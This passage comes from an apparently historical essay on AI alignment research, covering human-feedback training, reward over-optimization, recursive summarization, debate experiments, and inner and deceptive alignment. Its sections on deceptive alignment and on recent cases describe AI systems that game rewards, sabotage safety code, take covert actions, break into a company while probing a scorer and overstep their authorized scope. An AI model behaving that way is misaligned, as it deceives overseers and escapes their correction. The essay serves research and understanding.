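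The July 2026 revision of the prover–estimator paper contains no such experiment. Its central empirical question is still how to build the protocol's main features into training with language models. Work on the theory has continued, and in October 2026 Li and colleagues proposed another protocol. They credit prover–estimator debate with avoiding obfuscated arguments only for problems that people can split in a sufficiently stable way.

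## Human feedback for language models, 2019–2021

Amplification and debate both need a system that can ask questions, answer them and argue in words, and in 2018 no system could do this well. The OpenAI team had worked around the problem with hand-written programs, games about pixels and human debaters. In 2019 some of the same researchers began to use human judgments to train language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. In *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI called language "a necessary ingredient" for amplification and debate. People also express much of what they value in words, and they could not convey it by comparing clips of simulated robots.

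### Four tasks for GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the 2017 preference method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They thought language models were unlikely to be ready for amplification or debate in full generality, so they chose simpler tasks. Two tasks were to continue a book excerpt, one with positive and happy text and the other with vividly descriptive text. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

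Labelers hired through the company Scale AI read each text with four of the model's attempts and picked the best. Four options made better use of their time than two, because much of the work lay in reading the original text. The reward model learned a score r(x, y) for each text x and response y, using the 2017 formula extended to four options. Training then raised a total reward with two parts:

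R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write it. The second part is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its size. With β at 0.1, the value the researchers used for news articles, a summary that training has made a thousand times more likely loses about 0.7 points. The penalty keeps the text readable and similar to the text the reward model learned from. When the researchers removed it, a model rewarded for positive text wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

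On the style tasks, labelers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% of the time for descriptive text. For positive text, 77% of the time they preferred the trained model's continuations to those of a model whose reward came from a program that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Collecting 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made little difference.

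### The summarizer that copied

Summaries took 60,000 comparisons, and by the labelers' own verdicts the results were spectacular:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers preferred the model's summary to a human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred the text's first three sentences to a human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Sentences the model copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |
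| Model summaries that the researchers judged accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The model had learned to copy from the text with some skill. It usually skipped greetings and other empty openings, but the labelers liked the first three sentences of the text even better than the parts it chose.

Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for the labelers' preference for copying. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. A version of GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more, but it often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly, and only 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. Accuracy doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The second explanation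 was that labelers wanted to work fast and used a shortcut, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it."

This was a small failure of the training signal. The reward model had learned what the labelers chose, so a better one would have rewarded copying just as much. Unlike the evaluators of the simulated robot hand in 2017, these labelers could have judged the work properly if they had taken the time. The same labelers also supplied the final scores, so the 96% mostly measures how well the model had learned to produce what they preferred. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the summaries themselves.

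Low agreement between researchers and labelers was another sign of trouble. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the pace of the work, because they collected judgments while the model was training and had about half an hour to get each answer back. By the time they identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

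A change to the code mistakenly reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that labelers would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had instructed labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt training, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line.

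### Closer supervision of the labelers

A year later the Reflection team, which Christiano now led, returned to Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. They put much of their effort into managing the labelers, whom they paid by the hour regardless of output and trained on examples with explanations. They also answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which helped them notice ambiguities. The researchers now collected judgments in large batches between rounds of model training, so they had time to check them.

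On a sample of these comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers with each other 73%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because random choices between two summaries would agree half the time. But labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Some of the remaining disagreement was noise, since researchers who discussed a comparison first agreed about 95% of the time.

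Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on better human judgments to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better than both, but its summaries were longer, and length explained about a third of its lead over an imitation model of the same size. After a correction for length, labelers preferred its summaries to the users' about 65% of the time. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had not trained on any itself.

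The comparison is not entirely fair to imitation, because Reddit users often summarize their posts carelessly and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have their labelers write an equivalent number of good examples. The team's later project on books ran the test with such examples, on short passages. Up to about 10,000 examples or comparisons, a mixture of the two did about as well as written examples alone. Beyond that, the mixture did better, and each comparison took a third as long as writing an example.

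### Pushing a reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimization, the problem that arises when a model is trained too hard to maximize a reward model's score. They trained several models against an earlier version of their reward model, varying β so that some could drift much further from the original model than others. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the users' own.

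The summaries improved under light optimization. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually, the higher the predicted preference, the less people liked the summaries. The researchers measured drift by the average of the logarithm in the penalty, which was 14 and 18 for their two final models. When a model had drifted to about 250, its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its other summaries used nearly the same words about landlords, roommates and girlfriends, though each still gave the rough gist of its post.

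Tests of the final reward models suggest how such a style can get a high score. The larger model favoured long summaries more than people did. The smaller one usually gave a good summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and many asked for advice. The over-optimized summaries regularly end in pleas for help, which may be an extreme form of the same bias.

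Copying and over-optimization are separate problems. The copying model satisfied labelers who were applying the wrong standard, whereas the over-optimized model scored well on a reward model that no longer predicted what labelers wanted. More or better data helps with over-optimization, but slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. The practical remedy is to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, but choosing the limit requires knowing where quality starts to fall. Here people could find out by reading the summaries. On a task that nobody can judge, developers would see the predicted score rise and have no human ratings to compare it with.

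The reward model still did much better than the usual automatic measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected with the reward model.

### Summarizing a book in pieces

In September 2021 the team, by then called Alignment, applied decomposition to a task that takes people many hours. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, managed the project with Christiano. In *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), OpenAI described it as "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". Other researchers had already split questions into parts for language models, but only once per question. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang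 and colleagues (2021) split whole novels over several levels:

1. A program cuts the book into short passages, and the model summarizes each one.
2. The program joins a run of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarizes the joined text.
3. The process repeats until a single summary of the book remains.

Each step was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. The model's input also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit, which provide some context from earlier in the story.

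Labelers first wrote example summaries and then compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on both. A labeler judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a series of summaries from the level below at higher levels. Labelers could therefore provide training data without reading whole books, which would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

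Wu and colleagues considered this a form of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. Because a program did the splitting, the project could not show whether people can divide harder questions. They still called that an open question, citing Ought. They also left out the distillation step. Their models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, far too few for a book.

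The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model could have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human-written summaries scored no higher than these, but the model's average was far below the human average.

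### Errors that travel upward

Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. An error in a passage's summary carries over to the next level, where the labeler has no way to recognize it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, someone asks for a character's hand, and the passage doesn't make clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler at the next level sees the marriage proposal but not the original passage, and so should reward a summary that repeats the error.

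Other faults came from what each step left out. The summaries often read as lists of events. A model trained only on labelers' written examples spent two sentences of its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* on a woman named Laura who had breast cancer, just before a sentence on policy in the Middle East. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later, and an early summary may already have dropped it. Love or resentment can build through hints that are each too slight to mention. Ought had the same problem with film reviews.

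More training on the upper levels did not solve these problems. Models trained only on the first few passages of each book and the first summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was partly because each improvement at the lower levels changes the text that the upper levels have to summarize, so the model keeps receiving input unlike its training data.

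### Hard to judge, or only slow?

All three papers discussed future work on tasks beyond human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's output, and suggested training other systems to help. In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI said the book project was meant to test techniques that could work when outputs are "difficult or time-consuming for humans to evaluate".

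The team improved training on tasks that people could mostly judge. Anyone can check a summary of a Reddit post in a few minutes, but checking a summary of a novel takes days. The book project paid two people to read each book, and its final ratings depended on them. The project therefore addressed expensive oversight, the problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described in 2016. It left open what to do when even unlimited reading would not reveal the right answer.

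The work still laid groundwork for debate, which needs a reward model that can stand in for a human judge of arguments in ordinary language. By 2020 the team knew how to train a reward model for summaries and had seen how it fails. The same training method became a key part of products such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

In the Alignment Forum discussion *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, a commenter writing as one of the team called the book project "a first experiment in doing recursive oversight" and thought the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting a task. The commenter also argued that getting a model with a short context window to handle a whole book had more to do with capabilities than with alignment. Researchers would practise oversight better, in the commenter's view, by supervising models on the longest text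 they can process at once, and interesting decompositions would probably require a longer context window than GPT-3's.

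## Inner alignment and interpretability in the team's plans and since

Better judges, better reward models and better ways of splitting a task all improve the training signal. But even if every output got exactly the reward it deserved, training would still favor any system that produced good outputs, whatever goal it was pursuing. Two systems with different goals can behave identically throughout training and then diverge in a situation that training never included. The OpenAI team could therefore have solved scalable oversight completely and still have produced an untrustworthy system.

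Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues worked out this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a year after the debate paper. They called the two problems outer and inner alignment.

### How training could produce a system with its own goal

Hubinger and colleagues use the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. A training program is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of a neural network. The network it finds may only apply fixed rules, or it may run a search of its own. They call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word proposed as the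 opposite of "meta", and no programmer writes its objective.

They expected varied tasks to favour such networks, and illustrated the reason with a simple model. A training program has a total amount of optimization, P, to spend on N situations that each require different behaviour. It can spend everything on tuning habits, which gives each situation P/N. Or it can spend part of the total, f(x), on building a search that contributes x in whatever situation arises. Each situation then gets

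(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search uses 200 of it but contributes 50 to each situation. With two situations, habits alone provide 500 for each, and building the search lowers this to 450. With ten situations, the search raises the figure from 100 to 130, and with a thousand, from 1 to about 51. A preference for simple networks also favors search, because a method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Amplification and debate were meant to train systems to answer almost any question, which is about as varied as a task can be.

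If the network does run a search, two separate choices determine its behaviour:

θ* = the settings θ whose policy π_θ scores highest on O_base

π_θ = the policy that scores highest on O_mesa, given θ

O_base is the training objective, and O_mesa is the network's own objective. Training performs the first selection, and the network performs the second. Because O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line, training can select between internal goals only through the behaviour they lead to.

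### Why the wrong goal can score well

Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things get the same score. In a maze with a blue door and red furniture, the second agent will navigate competently to the furniture instead of the door.

More varied mazes would fix this, but another example is harder to deal with. A button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else can turn it on, and the agent is rewarded for light. An agent that values light and one that values pressing the button will both press it as often as they can. The training data distinguish the two goals, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training selects on behaviour, which is the same for both agents.

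A substitute goal can even have advantages over the intended one. Many substitutes usually fit the training data, and some will be simpler. They can also take less thought to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain takes much less thought. Similarly, training may favour a system that pursues something easy to measure over one that has to calculate how each action affects the true objective.

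Some substitute goals cause trouble only when a system becomes more capable. A cleaning robot might have the goal of reducing the amount of stuff in existence, and mistakenly believe that cleaning destroys dirt. It would clean well until it learned that the dirt still exists after being removed.

The most serious case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training won't change its different goal. For example, a robot will make five trips, the first two of them in training. On each trip it can go to corner A, which earns the reward, or corner B, which is its own goal. If it goes to B during training, training will change its goal to A. A robot that knows all this can reach B three times by going to A twice and then to B, but only once if it goes straight to B.

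Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The system's goal must extend beyond the next training update, it must know enough about what training rewards to act accordingly, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. More training can then make the problem worse, because each correction may teach the system more about what its trainers reward without changing its goal.

Checking the system's answers would not reliably expose it either. Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses the number RSA-2048 to show why. A system could behave well unless its input contained the number's factors. Testers could not produce such an input without factoring the number, but someone may publish the factors one day. The same number hid an error from an honest debater in the obfuscated arguments problem, and here it hides a whole pattern of behaviour from the testers.

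Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative. They had no precise general definition of an optimizer, and they did not think the systems of 2019 contained dangerous ones. It was unclear what kind of training would give a system goals that persist after an update. A deceptive system also needs extra computation to watch for a chance to defect, so training that penalizes slow computation might favour an honest one, although the difference could be tiny on hard tasks. If advanced systems are collections of habits rather than optimizers, the problem does not arise in this form. They said approaches such as amplification and debate are hard to assess until researchers know how likely these problems are.

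### Division of labour

The team's record could mean that it overlooked inner alignment, or that it left the problem to methods that were supposed to work alongside amplification and debate.

The researchers' own writing supports the second reading well. In the debate paper, Irving and colleagues warned that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues", and they expected to need other methods even if debate worked. They also proposed giving each debater the other's activations, the numbers the other's network had computed on earlier turns, so that the two would become almost one system arguing with itself. Training would treat these numbers as fixed, so that neither debater learned to shape its own activations to influence the other. Irving and colleagues thought that sharing activations would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute".

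The judge would still see only the debaters' words. Irving's 2019 slides gave an example in which Bob says that Alice is recommending an answer only because she is trying to take over the world. The judge asks for evidence, but Bob has none that a person can inspect. Irving wanted a version in which Bob wins by pointing to Alice's malicious thought directly.

He thought this would require combining debate with interpretability, which can connect activity inside a network to its inputs, its outputs or other parts of the network. A very capable system would have far too many thoughts for people to examine, but a debater who knows where a bad thought is can point the judge to it, just as a debater can point the judge to one faulty step in a long proof. Interpretability would give the judge something to look at, and debate would narrow down where to look.

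Irving also saw why pointing to a thought might be difficult. Each artificial neuron adds up signals from many others, and training averages over many examples, so a thought may be a statistical tendency with no single location. An image classifier, GoogLeNet, raised its estimate that a picture showed pole dancing because a woman was standing next to what was really a punching bag. Irving noted that this might be a valid inference from the training data and still be a bad one to act on. To show the judge such a thought, debaters would have to argue about statistics, and the 2018 rules handled such arguments badly.

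Christiano had thought about the problem too. In February 2018, months before the debate and amplification papers appeared, he wrote that good average performance would not be enough for powerful systems, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He was less concerned about honest mistakes than about failures in which a system uses its intelligence against people. He described three ways to look for these:

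- In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the first one fail, and the first then trains on them. But if finding each new failure takes twice as long as finding the last, the search will always miss some.
- In verification, researchers prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. This requires a formal definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has.
- With transparency, people look inside the system for signs that it would behave differently under other conditions.

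Christiano argued that transparency might work because a harmful plan takes intelligence, and training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. The parts behind a future betrayal should therefore be active on the training data, where people can look for them. He also warned that many rounds of training against whatever people found might remove only the failures they can recognize.

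He thought all three techniques were more promising with an overseer much smarter than the system being examined, which amplification was supposed to provide. It therefore made sense to solve oversight first, because the overseer that judged a system's answers could also help with inner alignment by judging what was happening inside the system.

The difficulty is that the overseer consists partly of the system it oversees. Hubinger, in a post based on research he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, separates this into two problems: how a trustworthy overseer could correct an untrustworthy system, and how to keep the overseer trustworthy when it is made of copies of that system. An overseer built from an earlier model might help with the second problem, as long as no model can become deceptive and fool it between inspections.

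The post also develops Christiano's proposal for making adversarial training easier. The adversary only has to describe an input that would make the system misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce it. The overseer then estimates how likely such an input is and what the system would do with it, and training penalizes the system according to the estimated risk.

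Without some method of this kind, a clean record in training is weak evidence. Suppose each step has the same unknown chance of failure, and every value of that chance seemed equally likely before training. After a million steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is still about 50% over the next million steps, and about 1% over the next 10,000. These figures also assume that use resembles training exactly, an assumption a deceptive system would exploit.

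### How little existed by 2020

Almost nobody had built or tested any part of these plans. Irving and colleagues did not test shared activations. Their only formal experiment used untrained debaters, and Irving's slide on the hybrid of debate and interpretability ends with "Details unclear for now". Hubinger's post is a conceptual analysis. In 2018, Christiano described himself as an outsider to adversarial training, verification and transparency, and wrote that he was not working on any of them.

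The experiments the team chose in 2019 also could not have shown what an AI system trained to debate under the same rules would end up pursuing, however good the results. The debaters were people, and the experimenters told them which side to argue for. This is a sensible way to test whether a set of rules favours honesty, but human debaters have no activations for a judge to inspect, and they do not acquire their goals from the rules of the game.

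OpenAI had separate sub-teams for interpretability and robustness. Debate and amplification both relied on other people's work to make them safe, and it is fair to say that the researchers intended a division of labour. But by 2020 no published experiment had put the parts together, so "omission" comes closer to describing what they had done.

This order of work is easier to defend for amplification than for debate. Amplification was supposed to produce the overseer that the other techniques needed, so it made sense to begin there. Debate's safety argument is that honesty wins under optimal play, but after training the system is supposed to give its answer without a debate. The argument does not cover a system that argued honestly only because honesty won debates, and such a system might have no reason to stay honest once nobody was going to challenge it.

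### Why the 2020 survey added a second half to each proposal

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) thought that most writing on amplification, debate and similar approaches had concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. For each proposal, he asked whether people would like a system that pursued the training objective, whether training would produce such a system, whether a developer could train it without losing its lead over others, and whether the result would be useful enough to replace less safe systems.

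Amplification and debate on their own mainly address the first. Consider amplification by imitation, which aims at the imagined tree of people that Christiano called HCH. Even if every answer from that tree would be good, a model that gives the same answers in training might be giving them for some other reason. Hubinger therefore paired each approach with a method for inspecting the model:

| Approach | Added inspection | A difficulty Hubinger saw |
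|---|---|---|
| Amplification by imitation | The person, with the model's help, examines the model whenever its training target changes | A model that has already become deceptive may hide it |
| Amplification by imitation | The same overseer's findings count against the model throughout training | The model may learn to pass inspection without being safe |
| Amplification by approval | As in the row above | Training for approval also rewards fooling the person who inspects |
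| Debate | Each debater examines earlier copies of the other and shows the judge what it finds | It is hard to practise catching deception without creating deceptive models |

The first two rows present a dilemma. If inspectors look only occasionally, they may arrive after the model has learned to conceal its reasoning. Constantly feeding their findings into training might steer the model away from deception before it starts, but might also train it to have reasoning that looks harmless. Hubinger suggested looking for a simpler property that rules out deception, and his candidate was myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what the tree of people would say, and ignores the answer's later effects. It would have no reason to behave well now in order to get its way later, but nobody knew how to check for myopia reliably.

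Debate has an additional problem in Hubinger's version, because the second debater has to defend the second most likely answer and so will make arguments it does not believe. Inspectors would have to distinguish this ordinary insincerity from the dangerous kind. The problem is smaller under the rules of Irving and colleagues, which allow both debaters to give the same answer.

The survey compares designs on paper, and Hubinger warned that their inventors might not endorse his versions. Still, it shows how much of the safety case depended on tools for inspecting models. In nearly every entry, his assessment of inner alignment hinges on how good those tools will be.

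Daniel Ziegler, the OpenAI researcher who had led the 2019 work on GPT-2, later worked directly on the neglected half. In episode 17 of AXRP (2022), he credited Christiano with dividing alignment into two main problems. The first is that oversight is hard, and the second is that in some situations one bad action could be a catastrophe and good average performance is not enough. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) addressed the second problem, using a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued stories, and a separate classifier had to block every continuation in which someone got hurt.

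People, some using a software tool, searched for injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports that finding a new failure then took about twice as long, going from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. Someone willing to spend an hour could still find one, though. The classifier also had no goal of its own and wasn't hiding anything, so the experiment tested the easier part of Christiano's proposal.

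### Four recent cases

By 2025, AI systems were capable enough for researchers to test some of these worries. Bad behaviour can come from a fault in the training signal, if training rewarded the behaviour, or from a wrong goal, if the system learned to pursue something that training had not rewarded as such. The public evidence often does not show which is the cause.

The clearest case comes from Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat because the reward signal was flawed. At about the same point, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research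 12% of the time.

A further experiment separated the two faults. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as readily, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards and the tricks the model learned were the same, so the difference lay in what else it learned from them. This is good evidence that a training signal does not determine what a system will do elsewhere. The spread of the misbehaviour counts as a case of learning the wrong goal, if "goal" can include a general disposition. But a signal that never rewarded cheating would also have prevented the spread, so the case also supports work on oversight.

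In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. Training OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against such actions reduced their rate from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often in their written reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. The training may have changed what the models aim for, or it may partly have taught them to recognize a test, and their behaviour in tests cannot fully separate the two explanations.

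In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were trying more to understand how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers. Their training may have sometimes rewarded gaming a score, in which case the problem began with a faulty training signal. Or they may have come to pursue scores for their own sake, even if the training rewards were sound. Without a record of what their training rewarded, this case is undecided too.

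Even less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried in September 2026. Training might have rewarded finished tasks without penalizing overstepping, or it might have penalized overstepping whenever graders noticed, and the model learned something narrower than the rule. The first problem would call for better oversight, and the second for methods that reveal what the model learned.

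Researchers varied the training in two of the four cases. Apollo Research and OpenAI compared models before and after extra training, which left open what the models had learned from it. Anthropic's researchers kept the rewards the same and changed only the instructions, so only their case allows a fairly firm answer. The division of labour assumed that each group would know which failures were its own, but a faulty signal can produce a wrong goal, and the two can look the same from the outside. This makes the lack of a link between oversight and interpretability a bigger problem than it seemed in 2019.

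### Whose judgments count

The team also left open whose judgments a system should learn from. Irving's slides include the question "Which humans?" beside the statement that AI should do what humans want, but do not return to it. The debate paper suggests giving more weight to people who judge well, identified by how often they agree with a majority or by tests of reasoning and open-mindedness. That may help with questions that have a right answer. When two careful judges disagree because they value different things, a test of reasoning cannot determine which of them to follow, and a majority vote settles the question only for people who accept the choice of voters. In the experiments, the voters were mostly contractors and the researchers.

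## Debate and assisted judging after 2020

Most of the people behind debate and amplification left OpenAI within a few years. Irving moved to DeepMind before Amodei left in December 2020. Amodei co-founded Anthropic the next year, and Askell joined him there. Christiano left in early 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, where Barnes began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022. Her group became the independent organization METR a year later.

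### What each of them kept

Amodei and Askell kept working on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Both co-wrote the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which used a design Cotra had proposed, called sandwiching. The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and the weaker group tries to match the stronger one with the model's help. The study used known correct answers in place of the stronger group. Participants chatted with an unreliable model and did substantially better than the model did alone or than they had done unaided. Bowman and colleagues called chatting with the model a "trivial baseline strategy", and it offers no protection against a model that argues well for a wrong answer.

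Irving stayed closest to debate. At DeepMind he co-wrote a 2022 paper on teaching language models to support their answers with verified quotes, and he has worked on new debate protocols since 2023. In 2024 he moved to the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Barnes turned from training signals to measuring what AI systems can do.

Christiano still wanted to find out everything a model knows, but looked for ways that did not depend on arguments. In December 2021, he and his colleagues published a report on what they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted view looks fine, even though the system's internal activity may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The researchers wanted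 to train a "reporter", an extra component that uses this activity to answer questions about the vault.

People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that states what the system knows and one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe both get perfect scores. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people. Christiano's problem therefore combines the failure of the 2017 robot hand, which fooled evaluators through a camera, with the inner alignment problem, in which a wrong goal scores as well as the right one.

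### Critics and weak supervisors at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Leike, Wu and others developed the part of the original proposals in which one model helps people judge another. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries by imitating criticisms that people had written. The same network also wrote the summaries, so any information it had about their mistakes should have been available when it criticized them.

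In one example, a story about a quiet king who does everything himself ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The criticism identified the setting as a video game, so the summary could be corrected.

Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's criticisms. In summaries written to be misleading, they also found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but they were also generally better at criticizing their own answers.

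This is roughly the first move of a debate, except that the critic learned to imitate people rather than to win, and no opponent replied. Saunders and colleagues connected the work with both amplification and debate, because all three rely on the assumption that people can judge the help more easily than the original answer.

They also measured a limit that would apply to debate. A model can sometimes tell that an answer is flawed without being able to say what the flaw is. The researchers found no clear trend of this gap closing as models grew, so larger models probably still had relevant knowledge that they did not express in their criticisms. Christiano's reporter was meant to extract such knowledge, which debaters cannot use unless they can put it into words.

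In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining alignment work. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tried a different approach to weak supervision. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. Many of the labels were wrong, but GPT-4 still did better than the model that produced them. On language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers, even where they differed from the labels.

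Amplification improves the supervisor so that it remains more capable than the model in training, whereas here the supervisor stays weak and researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the labels were meant to convey without copying their errors. This may be harder with human labels, because a very capable model could learn to predict systematic human mistakes, which would fit the labels better than giving the right answers.

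In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied critic models to practical work, using RLHF to train them to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

But the critics sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. In debate, the opponent is supposed to expose such inventions, but McAleese and colleagues left that to the human reviewer.

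### Debating a story the judge has not read

Other researchers tested full debates. In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The first clear success was *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a New York University study in which people debated difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story but the judge had not. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotes that the software had verified. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team.

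Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has to defend the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half. They intended this as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the expert may be making the best possible case for a falsehood. The baseline is easy to beat, because a model trained with RLHF may be right much more than half of the time.

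The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories with stronger language models as debaters. Judges chose between two answers in both studies:

| Study | Debaters or consultant | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
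| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With human debaters, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy, and debate took about two thirds as much text. Debate may have done better because an opponent would supply key evidence that a dishonest consultant withholds. Judges had failed to get such evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed a useful piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found.

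Judges also stated how sure they were, and the researchers scored them by

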